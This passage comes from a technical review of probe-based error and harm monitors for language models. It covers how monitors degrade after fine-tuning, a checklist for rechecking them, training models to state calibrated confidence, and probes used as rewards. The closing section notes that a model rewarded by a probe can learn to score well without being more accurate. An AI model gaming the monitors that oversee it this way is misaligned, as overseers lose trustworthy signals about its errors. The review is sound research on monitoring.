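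The ordinary probes' losses are surprisingly large, given that Duan's refusal monitor used the same XSTest prompts and dropped by five points or more in only about one in ten fine-tuning tests. The ranking of monitors by fragility may therefore depend on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

### From harmful prompts to wrong answers

The monitors in these update tests were designed to detect harm, personal data, high stakes or prompts that the model should refuse. None was designed to detect wrong answers, so the results apply to error monitors only by analogy.

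Error monitors could well perform worse. They usually use the response as input, and in the 12 cases where Duan compared probes on the response with probes on the prompt, AUROC fell by 0.082 for the response probes and by 0.030 for the prompt probes. Fine-tuning also changes which of the model's answers are wrong.

Realignment may also preserve gaps in the old model's knowledge. The old and new models may answer the same question differently, so the developer has to run the same text, including both question and answer, through each. A perfect map would then reproduce the hidden state that the old model computes for that answer. If fine-tuning teaches a medical model a dose from a recent guideline that the old model was never trained on, the repaired probe might flag the right dose as an error.

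A developer who keeps the old model could skip the map and run the new model's answers through the old model with its original probe attached, though running a second model takes extra computation. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model detected invented names in another model's text nearly as well as in its own, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the information needed to check it.

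A few experiments tested error probes on models or versions other than the ones they were trained on. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution, whether it would be correct. A probe that used angles and came from a different model had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for one trained on the model itself. On GPT-OSS 20B, though, the transferred probes scored only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the transferred probes missed a signal that was present.

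*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports a similar test across pretraining checkpoints. A submodel probe still predicted correctness at the final checkpoint with an AUROC of about 0.75, while a probe that used LoRA adapters fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Obeso and colleagues' most accurate probes also use LoRA adapters, so the most accurate monitor at deployment may not be the one that stays most accurate as the model changes.

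Shire and Kim describe the study closest to this question, which examines probes that predict the errors of models that read images. Post-training mostly shifted all the probe's scores together, so their ranking held but the probabilities became miscalibrated. The study also shows that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. Higher scores could mean either that the model now makes more mistakes or that the probe has drifted, and a developer needs graded answers to determine which.

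### A checklist for an update

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and making cheap spot checks after quantization. The example below applies this to an error monitor. Before the update, its threshold flagged 10% of right answers and caught 57% of wrong ones. The figures are invented and assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| | AUROC | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers caught |
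|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.85 | 10% | 57% |
| After, old threshold | 0.78 | 25% | 66% |
| After, new threshold | 0.78 | 10% | 42% |
| Realigned, new threshold | 0.83 | 10% | 53% |

1. **Grade fresh answers.** The developer has the new model answer 1,000 questions from real use and grades the results. Suppose 800 are right and 200 wrong. If a language model does the grading, a person should check a sample, since a human annotator agreed with only 84% of the 50 automatic labels that Obeso and colleagues had checked.
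2. **Measure AUROC.** It has fallen from 0.85 to 0.78. With this many answers the standard error is about 0.02, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. The developer should also score the same answers by their probability, because the probe may no longer be worth running if that simpler signal does as well.
3. **Test the old threshold.** It now flags 200 of the 800 right answers. It also catches more wrong answers than before the update, so a developer who looked only at the errors caught would think the monitor had improved. A new threshold brings the false alarms back down to 80.
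4. **Measure recall at the fixed false-alarm rate.** At 10% false alarms the monitor catches 42% of wrong answers, 15 points fewer than before.
5. **Try realignment.** The developer fits the map on unlabelled texts, then repeats the previous three steps on the same graded answers. In the example, this recovers 11 of the 15 points.
6. **Retrain if the remaining loss matters.** This takes more labels, but not necessarily 25,000. For three of their models, Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on 2,000 labelled responses each and reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. The developer should compare the new probe with the realigned one on answers that neither the training nor the choice of threshold used. If both do badly, the next things to try are another layer or token, or a different signal such as agreement between samples.

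## Fine-tuning a model to report its own uncertainty

Most users can't use a probe because they see only a model's text, not its hidden states. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence in its text. Apart from calibrated rewards in reinforcement learning and training for varied samples, most of the training described so far changed error signals as a side effect. The experiments below train models specifically to report their uncertainty accurately.

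Researchers often call this ability metacognition, a term from psychology for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses "metacognitive calibration" for what ECE measures and "metacognitive sensitivity" for what AUROC measures.

### Targets from agreement between samples

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth built confidence targets from the models' own answers. They sampled several answers to each training question and recorded the share that agreed with the most common one. They then measured how often the most common answer was right at that level of agreement. Suppose nine samples in ten agree for each question in a group, but the most common answer is right for only 62% of the questions. Every question in the group gets a target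 of 0.62, and the model learns to give its most common answer along with that number.

GPT-4.1-mini improved greatly on new questions from the three datasets used for training:

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the higher AUROCs probably don't come from a different mix of errors. The starting ECEs are unusually high, though. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at most a quarter of the questions right, so GPT-4.1-mini presumably had to answer the maths problems without writing out its working.

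Steyvers and colleagues also used the raw share of agreeing samples as the target. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. This shows that the gain in ranking came from agreement between samples and the gain in calibration came from the graded answers. AUROC should change little, because replacing each level of agreement with its accuracy keeps the questions in the same order as long as more agreement means higher accuracy.

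Adding a little random noise to the targets hardly affected AUROC or ECE, but the trained model used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA with the noise and 12 without it. A developer who wants to set a threshold precisely needs that variety.

### Transfer to medicine and law

Steyvers and colleagues tested the trained model on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical questions and legal questions, none of which it had trained on. They also trained models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE, for the confidence that GPT-4.1-mini stated about single answers:

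| | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training the model to state its confidence raised AUROC by about 0.05 in all three new fields. Calibration transferred less reliably, and it got worse on misconceptions. The way the targets were built may explain this, because the same level of agreement between samples can correspond to different accuracy in different fields. If nine samples in ten agree, the answer might be right 62% of the time in trivia but 80% of the time in medicine, so a model that learned the trivia figure would be miscalibrated in medicine. A developer could adjust the stated confidence using some graded medical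 answers. In law, however, stated confidence would still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong, because its AUROC is only 0.63.

Models that learned to compare their confidence across questions became no better at rating their confidence in single answers, and vice versa. Comparison training contains no numbers, so it is unsurprising that it did not improve calibration, but one might have expected it to improve the ranking.

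Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines instead of one general sense of its own uncertainty. The results also fit a simpler account, in which both tasks use the same internal signal but the model has to learn separately how to express it in each format. Probing the hidden states of the two versions of Llama could help distinguish these accounts.

Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC in every new field. For Llama 3.1 70B, it also improved stated confidence, but it made the model slightly worse at comparing questions than training on comparison alone did.

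### What the trained confidence follows

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model relies on when it predicts its own accuracy. They trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, a model had to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option.

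Yax and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after training, but they measured confidence differently before and after. Before training, the model wrote its confidence as a number. Afterwards, the researchers read it from a linear probe trained together with LoRA adapters. Part of the rise may therefore come from the probe rather than from a change in the model. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) fitted probes to the hidden states of five unmodified open models before they answered. The probes' AUROCs were 0.05 to 0.11 higher than those of the models' stated confidence. Fitting a probe to each original model would have given Yax and colleagues a fairer baseline.

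A hidden-state probe doesn't always rank answers better than stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.76 for both in a model that forecasts events. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, but rescaling the stated confidence might have removed much of that difference.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's output. For a question with M options and an entropy H over them, it is

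$$C=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy, in the sense used for the targets, is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

After fine-tuning, the confidence Qwen3.5 9B reported on medical topics absent from training correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

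Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The medical test topics were new subjects, while the arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder training problems. When models trained on arithmetic got science or medical questions, their confidence also switched to following consistency. For individual questions, the further a question was from its nearest training examples, the closer the model's confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

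The subject may also matter. In arithmetic, a model can learn which kinds of sum it gets wrong from features of the question, such as the size of the numbers. But the wording of a medical question may not show that the model has learned a wrong fact. When models were trained on medicine or science, their reported confidence tracked the consistency of their answers, even on held-out topics from the same dataset.

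Trained confidence on unfamiliar questions is therefore largely a substitute for sampling that takes less compute. It may detect errors that vary between samples, but it will mostly miss those the model repeats every time. It also requires a second version of the model, since these adapters leave the network unable to answer questions.

### Uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B before and after training

Training could create the ability to report uncertainty or bring out a signal that was already there. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this on Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand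 it over.

The pretrained model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning. After training, the hidden states from which the model reports its confidence also contained more linearly readable information about that uncertainty. When the researchers altered hidden states along the relevant directions, the confidence reports changed while accuracy stayed mostly the same, which suggests that the model uses these directions to report its confidence.

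Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, even though its labels were only "answer" or "delegate". In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, transfer failed. One possible reason is that delegating and stating a confidence both involve judging a single question, while the second task in those experiments involved comparing two. An earlier study of the game, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), found that, after controlling for surface cues of difficulty, a model's decisions to answer in most cases followed its entropy more closely than its stated confidence did.

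The Llama study, though, compares the model's stated confidence with its own uncertainty, not with whether the answer was right. The two could match perfectly and the model could still report full confidence in a mistake it makes every time. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) does look at accuracy, and finds that the direction encoding it is almost perpendicular to the one encoding stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Both results could be true if stated confidence reflects how settled the model is on an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

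### Training towards a probe's score

If a probe can already detect a model's errors from its hidden states, the developer can use the probe's score as the target for stated confidence. The choice of training examples also matters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used a different target, based on how many of ten sampled answers to each question Gemma 3 4B got right. The planned experiment used only questions on which the most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

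An unplanned second run included the other questions and reached 0.774. The model now gave almost every answer either 5% or 95% confidence. At the only useful threshold, it flagged 77% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. Accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50% in both runs, so the wrong answers in the second training set can't be the main reason for the drop.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli used LoRA to train eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to state confidence that matched their own probes' scores. Before training, seven of the models had a probe AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, while their average stated confidence was around 95% to 99%. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.836 over six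 runs. A trained model can exceed 100% because it can combine information from many layers, while a linear probe usually reads only one.

The largest models were harder to train. Cacioli needed two stages of training at 70 billion parameters and had to read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the number the model wrote. These changes closed 66% of the gap to the probe.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning. They fitted a probe to the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, then sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question. In each response, they replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score and left the answer unchanged. They used another language model to help discard responses whose wording no longer matched the score, such as "definitely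 true" next to a confidence of 35. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

The table compares this with other methods for Qwen3 14B. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, and the last column averages three factual datasets that were not used for training:

| | TriviaQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178, 0.825 | 0.542, 0.715 |
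| Rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013, 0.825 | 0.274, 0.714 |
| Trained on share of right samples | 0.093, 0.878 | 0.227, 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048, 0.913 | 0.125, 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024, 0.928 | 0.113, 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe score per question | 0.012, 0.930 | 0.099, 0.785 |

Rescaling alone fixed calibration on the familiar dataset but not on the others, and it did not improve the ranking of answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the stated confidence directly with a version of the Brier score. It ranked answers best on the unfamiliar datasets. But when a response also included a confidence in its reasoning, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

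Surprisingly, probe scores made better targets than the share of right samples, even though that share estimates more accurately how often the model answers a training question correctly. Xi and colleagues separated the effects of the targets' order and values by combining the order of one set with the values of the other. Using the probe's values alone left ECE on the other datasets at 0.23, while using its order alone lowered it to 0.145. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's order because that information is already in its hidden states, but can only memorise the rest of the variation in accuracy.

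The probe mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. Errors that the model repeats also remain hard to catch. When the model chose the same wrong option on MMLU in all four orders of the options, the probe's average score was 0.67, and other confidence measures ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. The trained models got 84% of the MMLU questions right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 0.84 across them. A score of 0.67 may therefore give a weak warning, but it is far too high for answers that are always wrong.

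A model's trained confidence reports may also need checking after an update, just as a probe does. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trains LoRA adapters to report confidence and attaches them to other checkpoints of the model. In early experiments, the adapters transferred to later checkpoints only when they used each checkpoint's existing output layer instead of a separate confidence layer carried over from earlier training.

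### Probes as rewards

Copying a probe's score into a confidence report does not train the model to raise that score, though the report repeats the probe's mistakes. Rewarding the model for a good score is riskier, because the model can learn to get good scores from the probe without becoming more accurate.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Two monitoring probes find factual claims in the model's text and flag those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores form part of the reward for reinforcement learning. During training, these two probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model.

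False claims fell by 58% with the whole system running. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 came from placing these in the text, which made the rest of the response more careful. The model still made about 63 claims per response, so it had not simply become less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the claims with access to web search, so the improvement wasn't measured by the probes' scores. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both the probes and the evaluation.

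Prasad and colleagues tested the probes again after training, this time on the trained model's own hidden states. With corrections placed in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. Without corrections, the figures were 88% and 61%. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 before training, but that test used claims Gemini had already marked out. There are no matching figures for the original model, so it is unclear whether training weakened the monitor.

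Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes in a better-matched comparison. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 retractions or corrections, with the probes reading hidden states from either the original or the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same, which suggests that training had not made the probes worse at ranking, although the comparison used a single training run.

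*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) both found that newly fitted probes could still detect toxic or harmful text after a model was trained to produce less of it. If this also holds for wrong answers, a developer who uses a probe as a reward could fit a new probe after training and test it on answers that people have graded independently.
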